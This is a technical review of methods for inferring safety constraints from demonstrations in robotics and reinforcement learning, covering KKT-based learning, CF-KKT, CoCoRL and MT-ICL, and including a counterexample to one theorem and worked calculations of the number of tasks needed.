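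The learner usually recovers only part of the layer. Many of Chou and colleagues' examples use rewards that favour short paths. From these, the learner can infer little about a long straight wall, because no shorter path has just one state inside it. The dynamics also affect how much the learner recovers. A car with limited steering has few ways to get from one point to another, and if only one sequence of controls connects them, the learner has no alternative to compare with the demonstration.

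Recording continuous motion at intervals can also produce errors. A better trajectory may cross the obstacle between two recorded moments, and the learner then wrongly concludes that one of the recorded states is forbidden. The guarantee then holds only for an enlarged obstacle, with a margin equal to the top speed times the duration of the sampled piece. Chou and colleagues found this margin much larger than needed in practice, and further demonstrations removed the errors. The grid must also line up with the obstacle's edges, because each cell is either entirely safe or entirely forbidden.

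Finally, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with simple shapes, such as a box whose edges are unknown. If two points lie in every box that fits the data, so do all the points between them. The learner can then prove that states deep inside an obstacle are forbidden, including in the six-dimensional space of a robot hand's position and orientation. It also needs only a simulator, not the equations of motion.

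These stronger conclusions depend on the assumed shape. If the real obstacle takes three boxes to describe and the learner uses two, both its "guaranteed safe" and its "guaranteed unsafe" states can be wrong. The learner can add boxes until they fit the demonstrations, but this gives only a minimum number, because the demonstrations may never have come near some part of the obstacle. With a U-shaped obstacle, the two-box fit wrongly marked some safe space as unsafe after the second demonstration. The third demonstration required three boxes, and the error disappeared. An engineer who knows an upper limit on the number of boxes can restore the guarantee by using that many, although the learner may then prove less.

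### Solving for the reward and the constraint together

The learner needs the exact reward to know which trajectories are better. The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues never lists better trajectories, so it needs only the reward's formula. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold, apart from some irregular cases, for any locally optimal trajectory, meaning one that no small change would improve without breaking a constraint.

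Suppose a trajectory $\xi$ has return $G(\xi,\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ stands for the unknown numbers in the reward. It must satisfy an unknown constraint $g(\xi,\theta) \le 0$ and the known dynamics, written as $h(\xi) = 0$. The KKT conditions are

$$\nabla G(\xi,\gamma) = \lambda\,\nabla g(\xi,\theta) + \nu\,\nabla h(\xi), \qquad g(\xi,\theta) \le 0, \quad \lambda \ge 0, \quad \lambda\, g(\xi,\theta) = 0$$

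The gradient $\nabla G$ points in the direction that increases the return fastest. The equation requires the constraints to block that direction completely. The last condition allows the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to be positive only if the unknown constraint is binding.

For example, let a driver who travels at speed $v$ receive the reward $bv - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma v^2$. The learner knows $b$, the value of speed in that driver's task. It doesn't know $\gamma$, which reflects how much drivers mind using fuel, or the speed limit $\theta$. The conditions become

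$$\lambda = b - \gamma v, \qquad v \le \theta, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(v - \theta) = 0$$

A hurried driver with $b = 60$ travels at 30, so $\lambda = 60 - 30\gamma$. If $\gamma = 2$, then $\lambda = 0$, so the driver prefers to travel at 30 and the limit could be 30 or higher. If $\gamma < 2$, then $\lambda$ is positive and the limit must be exactly 30. The demonstration therefore fits a thrifty driver unaffected by the limit and a less thrifty driver who obeys a limit of 30 equally well.

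A relaxed driver with $b = 20$ travels at 20, so $\lambda = 20 - 20\gamma$. The conditions don't allow a negative $\lambda$, so $\gamma$ can't be above 1. It can't be below 1 either, because a positive $\lambda$ would put the limit at 20, and the hurried driver safely drove at 30. So $\gamma = 1$, and the hurried driver's multiplier is 30. Because that multiplier is positive, the limit is exactly the hurried driver's speed, 30. The two tasks together determine both unknowns, even though the speed limit never affected the relaxed driver.

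This works because both drivers have the same $\gamma$. Chou and colleagues likewise solve for one set of reward parameters across all demonstrations. If each driver could have a different $\gamma$, thrift alone might again explain the hurried driver's behavior.

Real problems contain many either-or conditions. For example, either the multiplier is zero or the constraint is binding, and a robot is outside a box if it is beyond at least one side. Chou and colleagues represent these choices with yes-or-no variables. If the reward is linear in $\gamma$, as in the driving example, and the obstacle is a union of boxes, the result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard software can solve. A state is guaranteed unsafe if no values of $\theta$ and $\gamma$ satisfy the conditions when that state is assumed to be safe. This guarantee holds for every reward that the formula allows.

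Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018) had already learned an objective and constraints together in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*. Chou and colleagues point out that the method handles only convex constraints, chosen from a fixed list of candidates.

### When reward and constraint trade off

What the learner can infer about constraints depends less on the number of unknown reward parameters than on the range of preferences they can describe. Chou and colleagues show this with demonstrations that go around a box-shaped obstacle. In one version, the reward has just two unknown weights, on horizontal and vertical movement, and each can be anywhere from −5 to 5. Weights of the wrong sign would make the demonstrator prefer the longest possible path, which would explain the detour even without an obstacle, so the learner can't prove that any state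 is safe or unsafe. In another version, the reward has 20 unknown weights, but all of them penalise long paths, and the learner recovers the obstacle exactly.

Relying on local optimality also limits what the learner can infer, because it compares each demonstration only with small changes to it. In one example, a wall of zero thickness would explain why small changes could not shorten the demonstrated paths, so the KKT method does not prove that any area is forbidden. Sampling distant, much shorter routes proves that a whole block is forbidden. Chou and colleagues show that, with complete sampling and globally optimal demonstrations, the older sampling approach can always learn at least as much as the KKT method.

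Complete sampling is infeasible for complicated robots, however, and the KKT method did better on them. In a simulated bar, a robot arm had to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or getting too close to the customer. The KKT method recovered all 15 unknown parameters of these constraints from five human demonstrations, while the sampling method failed to identify the bar top and the cabinet as obstacles. A second test used six demonstrations by a simulated quadrotor, with 23 unknown constraint parameters. The KKT method was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each of six reward weights, but it still recovered the positions of the buildings better than the sampling method, which was given the exact reward.

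Demonstrations show where a constraint's limit lies only when the constraint binds, so it helps to choose the tasks well. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. The learner represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its uncertainty at each point. It draws several plausible constraints from this model, finds the most uncertain point on each boundary, and picks a start and goal whose shortest connection should bend around that point. In tests on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm, this method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random, but it assumes that the reward is known.

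### Learning the dynamics as well

The KKT method of 2020 needs the equations of motion. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, learns the dynamics from the demonstrations and uses them to generate its own better trajectories. In the main setting, a neural network represents the constraint, with positive values for forbidden states. Training works as follows:

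1. Fit a second network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a 24-step piece of a demonstration, change its actions at random in 64 ways, and predict where each version would lead.
3. Estimate the return of each version and keep those that beat the demonstrator's own actions.
4. Train the constraint network to give positive values along the trajectories that were kept, and to agree with the demonstrations and an approximate form of the KKT conditions.

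The estimate in step 3 includes the value of the final state. Without it, a car that accelerated towards a dead end would look better than the demonstrator just because the piece ended before the car had to turn back.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a better piece must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. If the piece were safe, following it and then continuing in the best safe way would give a safe trajectory that beat the demonstration, so the demonstrator would not be optimal.

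In five simulated robot environments, 92% to 100% of the selected trajectories contained a real violation, even though the learned predictions are not exact. The proof shows only that at least one state in such a trajectory must be forbidden, but the training step raises the average constraint value over the whole trajectory. For a hopping robot with a limit on its foot angle, 8% of the selected trajectories broke the limit at the first step, compared with 72% at the last. CF-KKT can therefore learn to forbid some safe states, and unlike the method of Chou and colleagues, it does not identify states that are guaranteed to be unsafe.

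The approximate KKT conditions treat each time step separately. When Zhang and colleagues tried to enforce the full conditions over whole trajectories, training failed numerically in two environments and led to very low returns in the others. The approximate conditions are still useful. When trained on better trajectories alone, the constraint network rejected every recorded movement in a test set, safe or not. When trained with the approximate KKT conditions alone, it permitted too many movements in four of the five environments. With both, the proportion of movements it permitted was much closer to the true proportion of safe movements.

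In four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true obstacles as a share of their combined area. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns from recordings but needs additional ones that may include unsafe behaviour. CF-KKT also led to fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five robot environments (see the table below).

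CF-KKT learns the constraint without unsafe data, but the robots' final policies in these tests used the additional recordings, after the learned constraint had filtered them. Each environment had only one reward, so the tests don't show whether a learned constraint would work on a new task. One reason for doubt is that in two of the five environments, the hidden rule was a speed limit and the reward increased with speed, so nearly every better trajectory broke the rule. If breaking a rule didn't increase the reward, better trajectories wouldn't provide this evidence. Pooling tasks with different rewards should help, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

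### What happens without the true reward

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues replace the known reward with a neural network. One version learns only to predict reward values. This can fail even when the predictions are accurate, because the KKT conditions depend on the reward's gradient, and two functions with similar values can have very different gradients. The other version therefore also learns to match the gradient of the true reward. The table gives the average number of time steps spent in violation, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps:

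| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, true reward | CF-KKT, learned from values | CF-KKT, learned from values and true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

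When the network learned from values alone, violations rose in every environment, and in two of them CF-KKT did worse than ICSDICE. Matching the true gradients brought violations back to about the original level for the ant with a speed limit and for the half-cheetah. The ant with limited joint movement still had more than four times as many violations as with the true reward. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

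Zhang and colleagues conclude that CF-KKT can remain effective with a learned reward if the network preserves the reward's local gradients. But they trained the better version on the true reward's gradients, which requires knowing the reward function, and even the weaker version needs examples labelled with their reward values. Recordings of passing motorists contain neither gradients nor reward values. The experiment therefore tests how well CF-KKT tolerates an approximate reward, but does not test whether it could work with an unknown one.

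## What do the guarantees promise on a new task or in a new environment?

CoCoRL guarantees safety on each new task, whereas MT-ICL limits the average violation over many tasks. If the demonstrators were safe and the learner has their exact feature expectations, every policy that CoCoRL permits satisfies the constraints, whatever the new reward is. This holds after any number of demonstrations, and seeing more tasks reduces only the regret. MT-ICL's safety bound, by contrast, depends on how many tasks the learner has seen.

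With a single demonstration, CoCoRL's hull is one point, and the learner may follow only policies with exactly that demonstrator's feature expectations. It would stay within the limits even if the new reward favored tailgating, because the reward only affects which permitted policy it chooses, but it might achieve very little. The regret theorems of Lindner and colleagues assume that the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. If the reward comes from a different distribution, a CoCoRL learner can lose a lot of return but remains safe, whereas MT-ICL needs the same-distribution assumption for safety.

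### Theorem 3.5

Kim and colleagues assume that the training tasks and the new task are independent draws from one distribution. The set of candidate cost functions $\mathcal{C}$ is finite and contains the true one, $c^*$. To use a common cost limit of zero, they also assume that the demonstrators' true cost is at most zero on average and that, for every candidate, some policy has a cost of at most zero.

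For a task $\tau$ with reward $r_\tau$, let $\pi_\tau^*$ be the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_\tau$ the policy that the constrained learning step finds with a learned cost function and a limit of zero. Theorem 3.5 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of the cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_N$ from training satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_{c^*}(\pi_\tau) - J_{c^*}(\pi_\tau^*)\big] \le (\bar{\epsilon} + 3\epsilon)H, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[G_{r_\tau}(\pi_\tau) - G_{r_\tau}(\pi_\tau^*)\big] \ge -2\epsilon H$$

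As before, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the constraint player's average regret, which shrinks with more rounds of training. The new term $\epsilon$ is the error from seeing only a sample of tasks, which shrinks with more tasks. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows an average excess cost of 30 even if $\bar{\epsilon}$ is zero.

The proof of the reward bound starts from the rule that the constraint player may use only candidate constraints under which every observed demonstrator is safe. With enough training tasks, any such candidate probably also permits the demonstrators of at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of new tasks. On those tasks, the learner could copy the demonstrator, so its return is at least as high. On the rest, its return can be up to $2H$ lower, because returns lie between $-H$ and $H$. The average loss relative to the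 demonstrator is therefore at most $2\epsilon H$.

The proof of the safety bound repeats the single-task argument with averages over tasks. Let $\pi_{n,\tau}$ be the learner's policy for task $\tau$ under $c_n$. If the learner could see every possible task, the definition of regret would give

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_{c^*}(\pi_{n,\tau}) - J_{c^*}(\pi_\tau^*)\big] \le \bar{\epsilon}H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_{c_n}(\pi_{n,\tau}) - J_{c_n}(\pi_\tau^*)\big]$$

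Kim and colleagues argue that no term in the last sum is positive, so they drop it. The average excess over the rounds is then at most $\bar{\epsilon}H$, so at least one round meets this bound. Working from a sample of tasks adds $\epsilon H$ to the bound for errors in scoring the candidates and $2\epsilon H$ for new tasks whose demonstrators the learned constraint would forbid.

### A gap in the proof

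Dropping the last sum is not always valid. The learner and the demonstrator both have a cost of at most zero under $c_n$, but the learner's cost can still be higher. For example, if the demonstrator's cost is −1 and the learner's is 0, both are within the limit, but the difference is +1.

The following counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows that this can make the theorem fail. Each episode has one step and two possible actions, and every task has the same reward:

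| Action | Reward | True cost $c^*$ | Other candidate $c'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Risky | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The demonstrators always take the careful action, since any use of the risky one would push their true cost above zero. If training starts with $c'$, the learner takes the risky action, which $c'$ allows because its cost there is 0. The constraint player then compares the learner's cost with the demonstrator's. The learner's cost is higher by 1 under $c'$ but by only 0.5 under $c^*$, so the constraint player keeps $c'$ in every round and has no regret. All the assumptions hold, but the learner exceeds the true limit by 0.5 in every episode, however many tasks it sees.

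The problem disappears if costs can't be negative. A cost of at most zero is then exactly zero for both the learner and the demonstrator, so the terms that Kim and colleagues drop are zero. Their neural network meets this condition because it outputs only numbers between 0 and 1. But non-negative costs with a limit of zero describe hard constraints. For soft constraints, the theorem needs a further condition, for example that every demonstrator's cost is exactly zero under every learned cost function.

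### What an average over tasks allows

Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't guarantee safety on any particular task. An average excess cost of 0.01 allows one task in a hundred to exceed the demonstrator's cost by 1 if the other 99 have no excess. If excess costs can't be negative, at most one task in a hundred can have an excess of 1 or more, and at most one in ten can have an excess of 0.1 or more. Otherwise, an unusually cautious policy on one task could offset a violation on another, and we could infer little about either from an average of zero.

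Whether a guarantee about the average is good enough depends on the harm. The owner of many household robots might accept an average number of broken plates. A hospital would want to know which one task in a hundred would cause a violation, and the theorem doesn't show which. The guarantee also assumes that each type of task will be as common as it was in training. If a rare type becomes common, any violations it causes will also be more frequent.

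As in the single-task game, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of the $N$ cost functions is good, and the learner has to choose one with validation data. Validation can't measure violations directly because the true cost is unknown. It can show that a cost function forbids what new demonstrators do, which suggests too much caution, or that a learner earns far more reward than skilled demonstrators, which suggests that it is breaking a rule. Another option is to pick one of the $N$ cost functions at random for each new task. Because the proof bounds the average over all rounds, random selection satisfies the same bound on average, though it sometimes uses a poor constraint from early in training.

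### Safe on average, dangerous in a single run

Even for individual tasks, CoCoRL's safety guarantee covers only expected cost, because that is all a CMDP constraint limits. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with stricter safety limits, argues that a policy can meet such a constraint despite rare catastrophic failures if enough of its other runs are safe.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They propose a stricter test that also requires the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes to stay within the budget.

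None of the five standard algorithms tested on three simulated navigation tasks produced a policy that passed. In the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also broke the ordinary limit on average cost, so their failure doesn't show that this limit is too weak. One algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, kept its average cost within the budget on one task, at 19. However, its worst episodes still averaged 139, and its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

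In navigation, as Tetteh and Fleming penalised costs more heavily, returns fell towards zero while the worst episodes stayed far over the budget. On two simulated running tasks, however, several methods brought the worst episodes within the budget and kept returns high. One was to train an ordinary algorithm with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

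This matters for CoCoRL and MT-ICL because both pass their inferred constraints to algorithms that control expected cost. A CoCoRL learner can take risks that none of its demonstrators took. Suppose every demonstrator tailgates by 0.1 on every trip. A learner that tailgates by 1 on one trip in ten and not at all on the others has the same feature expectations, so its behavior lies inside the hull and counts as safe.

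Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe stricter definitions of safety. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay below the threshold with probability 1. They also use an inequality that connects the first of these with expected costs:

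$$\Pr[\text{at least one unsafe visit}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe visits}]$$

A limit on expected cost controls how often harm occurs if the cost counts harmful events without discounting. For example, if a rule limits the expected number of collisions per trip to 0.05, at most 5% of trips can include a collision. But the limit doesn't control how much harm can occur in a single run.

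An engineer can give CoCoRL some of this protection by choosing suitable features. For example, the state could include a running total of tailgating, and a feature could record when that total first passes 0.2. If no demonstrator ever passes 0.2, every point in the hull has a value of zero for this feature, so the learner is never allowed to pass 0.2 either. Hard constraints don't need this addition, because they already apply to every run.

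### Why the hull stays safe when the dynamics change

Suppose the transition model changes, for example because the other drivers become more aggressive, while the features, cost functions, thresholds and discount factor stay the same. Let $\mathbf{f}'(\pi)$ be the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ in the new environment. If this point lies in the old hull, the earlier proof of safety still applies, because the policy's true cost $\phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}'(\pi)$ is a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, none of which is above the threshold. The proof uses only the demonstrators' points, not the dynamics that produced them. The hull can therefore combine demonstrations from several environments, as long as they have the same costs and thresholds.

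The learner must work out its feature expectations in the new environment, using a model, a simulator or trial and error. Copying a demonstrator's policy is not enough, because the same policy can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another. For example, a driver who leaves a moderate gap might have a tailgating feature expectation of 0.1 among considerate drivers and 0.3 among aggressive ones who keep cutting into the gap. If the limit is 0.2, the policy is unsafe among the aggressive drivers. The hull excludes it there because 0.3 is higher than any safe demonstrator's value.

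The thresholds must also remain correct in the new environment. A following distance of ten metres may be safe on a dry road but not on ice, and demonstrations from dry roads don't reveal the distance needed on ice.

### Features that measure the harm, and features that stand in for it

The choice of features matters even more when the dynamics change. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a stone slab or walk around it. The demonstrations come from rainy days, when 10% of crossings end in a fall. The true rule allows at most 0.05 falls per trip on average. One demonstrator never crosses, and another crosses on half of all trips, which exactly reaches the limit. The robot must then work on dry days, when 2% of crossings end in a fall, and on icy days, when 40% do.

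Ignoring discounting, the share of trips on which CoCoRL lets the robot cross depends on the features:

| Features in the hull | Dry day | Icy day |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 100% (0.02 falls per trip) | 12.5% (0.05 falls per trip) |
| Crossings | 50% (0.01 falls per trip) | 50% (0.2 falls per trip) |
| Falls and crossings | 0% | 0% |
| Falls and crossings, if fewer of either is never less safe | 50% (0.01 falls per trip) | 12.5% (0.05 falls per trip) |

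A hull built on falls gives the best safe answer both in the rain and on ice. A hull built on crossings works in the rain, where every ten crossings lead to one fall on average, but on ice it permits four times as many falls as the rule allows. Its guarantee fails because the true cost depends on falls, so it is not a weighted sum of the features when crossings are the only feature.

With both features, the robot is safe but can't use the slab at all. Every point in the rainy hull has one fall for every ten crossings, but on a dry day there is one fall for every fifty, so the only point in the hull that the robot can reach is zero crossings and zero falls. The last row adds the engineer's knowledge that fewer falls or crossings never make a trip less safe, which makes most of the lost options available again.

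### When no permitted policy exists

If neither demonstrator had walked around the slab, the hull with both features would not contain the zero point. No policy would then be permitted on a dry day, even though every policy would be safer than it is in the rain.

This can't happen in the original environment, because the learner can always copy a mixture of the demonstrators. In a new environment, the same policies can have different feature expectations, and the hull may contain no point that any policy can reach. The risk is greatest when the features record every state and action. An occupancy measure has to satisfy

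$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = \mu_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The left side counts visits to $s$, and the right side counts starts there plus discounted arrivals from other states. Since arrivals depend on the transition model $P$, occupancy measures from the old environment will often be impossible in the new one.

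A linear programme can determine whether any permitted policy exists in a small environment with known dynamics. In the driving simulation, failing to find a permitted policy does not prove that none exists. Lindner and colleagues suspect that their optimiser sometimes missed permitted policies because it relied on random exploration. Their fallback controller stops before the intersection. Its safety depends on the designers' knowledge, not on the hull, so the designers would have to check it again for each new environment. For example, stopping might be dangerous if the driver behind is following too closely.

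### Why learned cost functions and classifiers transfer less well

Theorem 3.5 assumes that the dynamics never change, so MT-ICL has no guarantee in a new environment. In the slab example, a cost of 1 per fall and a cost of 0.1 per crossing give every policy the same expected cost in the rain, so no number of demonstrations in the rain can distinguish them. On ice, however, the second cost function permits four times as many falls as the first.

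A similar problem affects learned rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learned reward generalises to new dynamics and constraints only if it matches the expert's reward up to a constant. Demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can make a reward transferable, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) selects the dynamics in which further demonstrations would be most informative. Demonstrations under varied conditions would also help with the slab. If a safe demonstrator crosses it on every dry trip, a cost function that assigns 0.1 to each crossing must be wrong, because the demonstrator's cost would then be 0.1, above the limit of 0.05.

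Another difficulty is that a learned state classifier's labels can depend on the demonstrators' dynamics. Qadri and colleagues found that such a classifier can encode all the states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the demonstrators' cars need 20 metres to stop from a certain speed. The classifier then forbids driving at that speed within 20 metres of a tree. A car with better brakes needs only 10 metres, so the constraint is too strict for it and could even rule out a road it could use safely.

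A car with worse brakes might need 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the tree, the classifier labels the car's state as safe although a crash is already unavoidable. A planner with an accurate model of the car would still brake in time, because it could predict that the car would enter the forbidden 20 metres. A filter that checks only the current state would react too late.

Qadri and colleagues therefore think the main drawback of transferring an exact classifier is that the constraint may be too cautious, or infeasible if no policy can satisfy it. They also expect excessive caution when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that every state that dooms the more agile robot also dooms the less agile one. A less agile robot that avoids failure must stay out of every state that dooms it,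 and these include every state the transferred constraint forbids.

Real classifiers are not exact, however. New dynamics can take the learner to states absent from the training data, where the classifier's output is unreliable. CoCoRL avoids this problem because it measures the features in the new environment and compares their totals with those from safe demonstrations.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint for each of several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. In the braking example, this would shrink the forbidden zone towards the tree. But if just one learned constraint wrongly allowed a dangerous state, the combined constraint would too.

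The methods of Chou and colleagues declare a state unsafe only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids it. This separates states where a crash happens from states that lead to one. If a driver stays away from the road just in front of a tree, forbidding the tree alone is enough to explain this behavior, so that road never counts as guaranteed unsafe. If the assumptions about the constraint's shape are right, the resulting map of safe and unsafe states remains valid for a car with different brakes.

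The table compares the methods' promises when the demonstrators are safe and the data are exact:

| Method | What the learner must know | Promise on a new task | Promise under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL | features in which the true costs are linear | expected costs within the limits for every reward | the same if costs and thresholds are unchanged, but there may be no permitted policy |
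| MT-ICL | demonstrators' rewards and a set of candidates containing the true cost function | for hard constraints, a small average excess cost over tasks from the training distribution, for at least one learned cost function | none |
| Chou and colleagues, 2018 and 2020 | rewards (in 2020, up to parameters), dynamics and the form of the constraint | no violation if the plan uses only states guaranteed safe | the same if the planner knows the new dynamics |
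| Shared penalty (Known Reward IRL) | demonstrators' rewards | none | none |

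## How many distinct tasks are needed?

The number of tasks needed depends on the learner's goal. CoCoRL needs only one task for safety alone. A learner needs more tasks to earn the highest safe return on a new task, to recover the cost function, or to keep the average violation low. Lindner et al. and Kim et al. give formulas for these goals but don't work them out for particular cases. The task counts below are independent calculations. Some show that a formula requires far more tasks than necessary, and one shows that a formula sets a requirement that cannot be met.

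### Collecting the corners of the safe set

Theorem 3 of Lindner and colleagues is about zero regret, which means earning as much on a new task as the true constraints allow. It assumes that the demonstrators are optimal, that all rewards are linear in the features, and that the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards.

A linear reward reaches its maximum over the safe set at a corner. Apart from ties, each demonstrator's policy is therefore at a corner, and so is the best policy for the new task. If an earlier demonstrator's policy was at that same corner, the hull contains it and the regret is zero. This resembles the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have every kind, except that the learner needs only the corner that is best for the next task.

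Let $P(v)$ be the probability that corner $v$ is the best one for a random task. After $k$ demonstrations, $v$ is still missing with probability $(1-P(v))^k$, so

$$\Pr[\text{regret} > 0] \le \sum_v P(v)\,(1-P(v))^k$$

Suppose the safe set has $V$ corners and this probability should be at most $\delta$. Lindner and colleagues require each term of the sum to be at most $\delta/V$. Corners with $P(v) \le \delta/V$ meet this requirement automatically. For the others, they replace the factor $P(v)$ with 1 and arrive at

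$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/V)}{\log(1-\delta/V)}$$

The driving simulation has four features. If drivers could reach every combination of feature values between zero and each feature's limit, the safe set would be a four-dimensional box with $2^4 = 16$ corners. For a failure probability of 5%, the formula then requires 1,843 tasks.

Most of these tasks are unnecessary, because new tasks rarely need the corners that demonstrators rarely show. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study the same sum and show that $p(1-p)^k$ is at most $1/(ek)$ for every $p$. The sum is therefore at most $V/(ek)$, so $k \ge V/(e\delta)$ tasks are enough. For 16 corners, this gives 118 tasks.

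This bound is nearly as low as possible. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that, once tasks clearly outnumber corners, the worst distribution has one common corner and the rest equally rare. Evaluating the sum for that distribution shows that, for 16 corners, 110 tasks are always enough but 109 are not. If all 16 corners are equally likely, 47 tasks are enough.

| Features | Corners of the box | Theorem 3 | $V/(e\delta)$ | Exact worst case | Corners equally likely |
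|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 349 | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,843 | 118 | 110 | 47 |
| 8 | 256 | 43,726 | 1,884 | 1,876 | 766 |

The 5% is an average over random draws of the training tasks as well as over new tasks, so an individual learner may do worse. However, missing a corner sometimes reduces the return only slightly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, no return exceeds 10, so a 5% chance of missing the best corner reduces the expected return by at most 0.5.

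### Corners that no rule created

Lindner and colleagues estimate that the safe set typically has on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ corners for $n$ cost constraints and $d$ features. This counts only the cost constraints, but the dynamics also limit the safe set. In the square formed by the limits on speeding and tailgating, those two limits meet at only one of the four corners. The other three exist because nobody can speed or tailgate by a negative amount.

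If the features record every state and action, the dynamics can create very many corners. An environment with 100 states and five actions has $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$. If every policy visits every state, each of these policies is a separate corner before we add any constraints.

A corner matters only if it is best for some task that actually occurs. The learner can't list these corners in advance, because it knows neither the constraints nor the rewards, but it can use the demonstrations to estimate the probability that a new task will need a corner it hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which Berend and Kontorovich describe, is the share of demonstrations whose corner appears exactly once. For example, if 4 of 118 demonstrators are at corners that nobody else chose, the estimate is about 3.4%. It is slightly too high on average, which is safer than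 being too low. The learner has to recognise when two demonstrators are at the same corner, which is harder when it has only estimated their feature expectations.

When infinitely many corners matter, no single number of tasks is enough for every distribution. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the missing probability can fall arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distribution. In that case it makes more sense to ask how quickly the regret becomes small than when it reaches zero.

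### Demonstrators who are not quite optimal

Theorem 4 of Lindner and colleagues replaces optimal demonstrators with Boltzmann-rational ones, who choose a safe policy $\pi$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{\beta G_r(\pi)}$. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to the optimum. The theorem asks for

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/V)}{\log\left(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\right)}$$

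With 16 corners, four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the exponential is $e^{-40}$ and the formula gives about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ tasks. This number rises as the demonstrators become more rational, although perfectly rational demonstrators need only 1,843 tasks under Theorem 3. The formula gives 313 tasks for nearly random demonstrators with $\beta = 0.1$, and zero at $\beta = 0$.

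These results are absurd because the proof treats a density as a probability. It relies on the lemma that a demonstrator chooses any given safe policy with probability at least $e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}$. (The lemma's proof ends with $d^2$ in place of $d$.) But the safe policies form a continuum, so the probability of choosing any exact policy can be zero even if the density is positive everywhere. A Boltzmann demonstrator almost never lands exactly on a corner, so a task with a single best corner will still have some regret after any finite number of demonstrations. The theorem's claim about the limit still holds, because demonstrators eventually land arbitrarily close to every corner and the expected regret tends to zero.

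The theory of random polytopes, which studies the convex hulls of random points, shows how fast this happens. Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, compares a convex set with such a hull by means of their support functions. A support function gives the largest value of $\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{x}$ over a set, which is the best return for a reward with weights $\mathbf{u}$. The difference between the two support functions is therefore exactly the policy regret. Averaged over all directions $\mathbf{u}$, it shrinks at the following rates, which Brunel collects from earlier work:

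| Where the demonstrations lie | Average regret shrinks as | Extra tasks needed to halve it when $d = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| evenly inside a safe set with flat sides | $k^{-1/d}$ | 16 times as many |
| evenly inside a smoothly curved safe set | $k^{-2/(d+1)}$ | 5.7 times as many |
| on the boundary of a smoothly curved safe set | $k^{-2/(d-1)}$ | 2.8 times as many |

The last row describes optimal demonstrators whose rewards point in many directions. The finite problems in this literature have safe sets with flat sides, so the first row applies to careless demonstrators.

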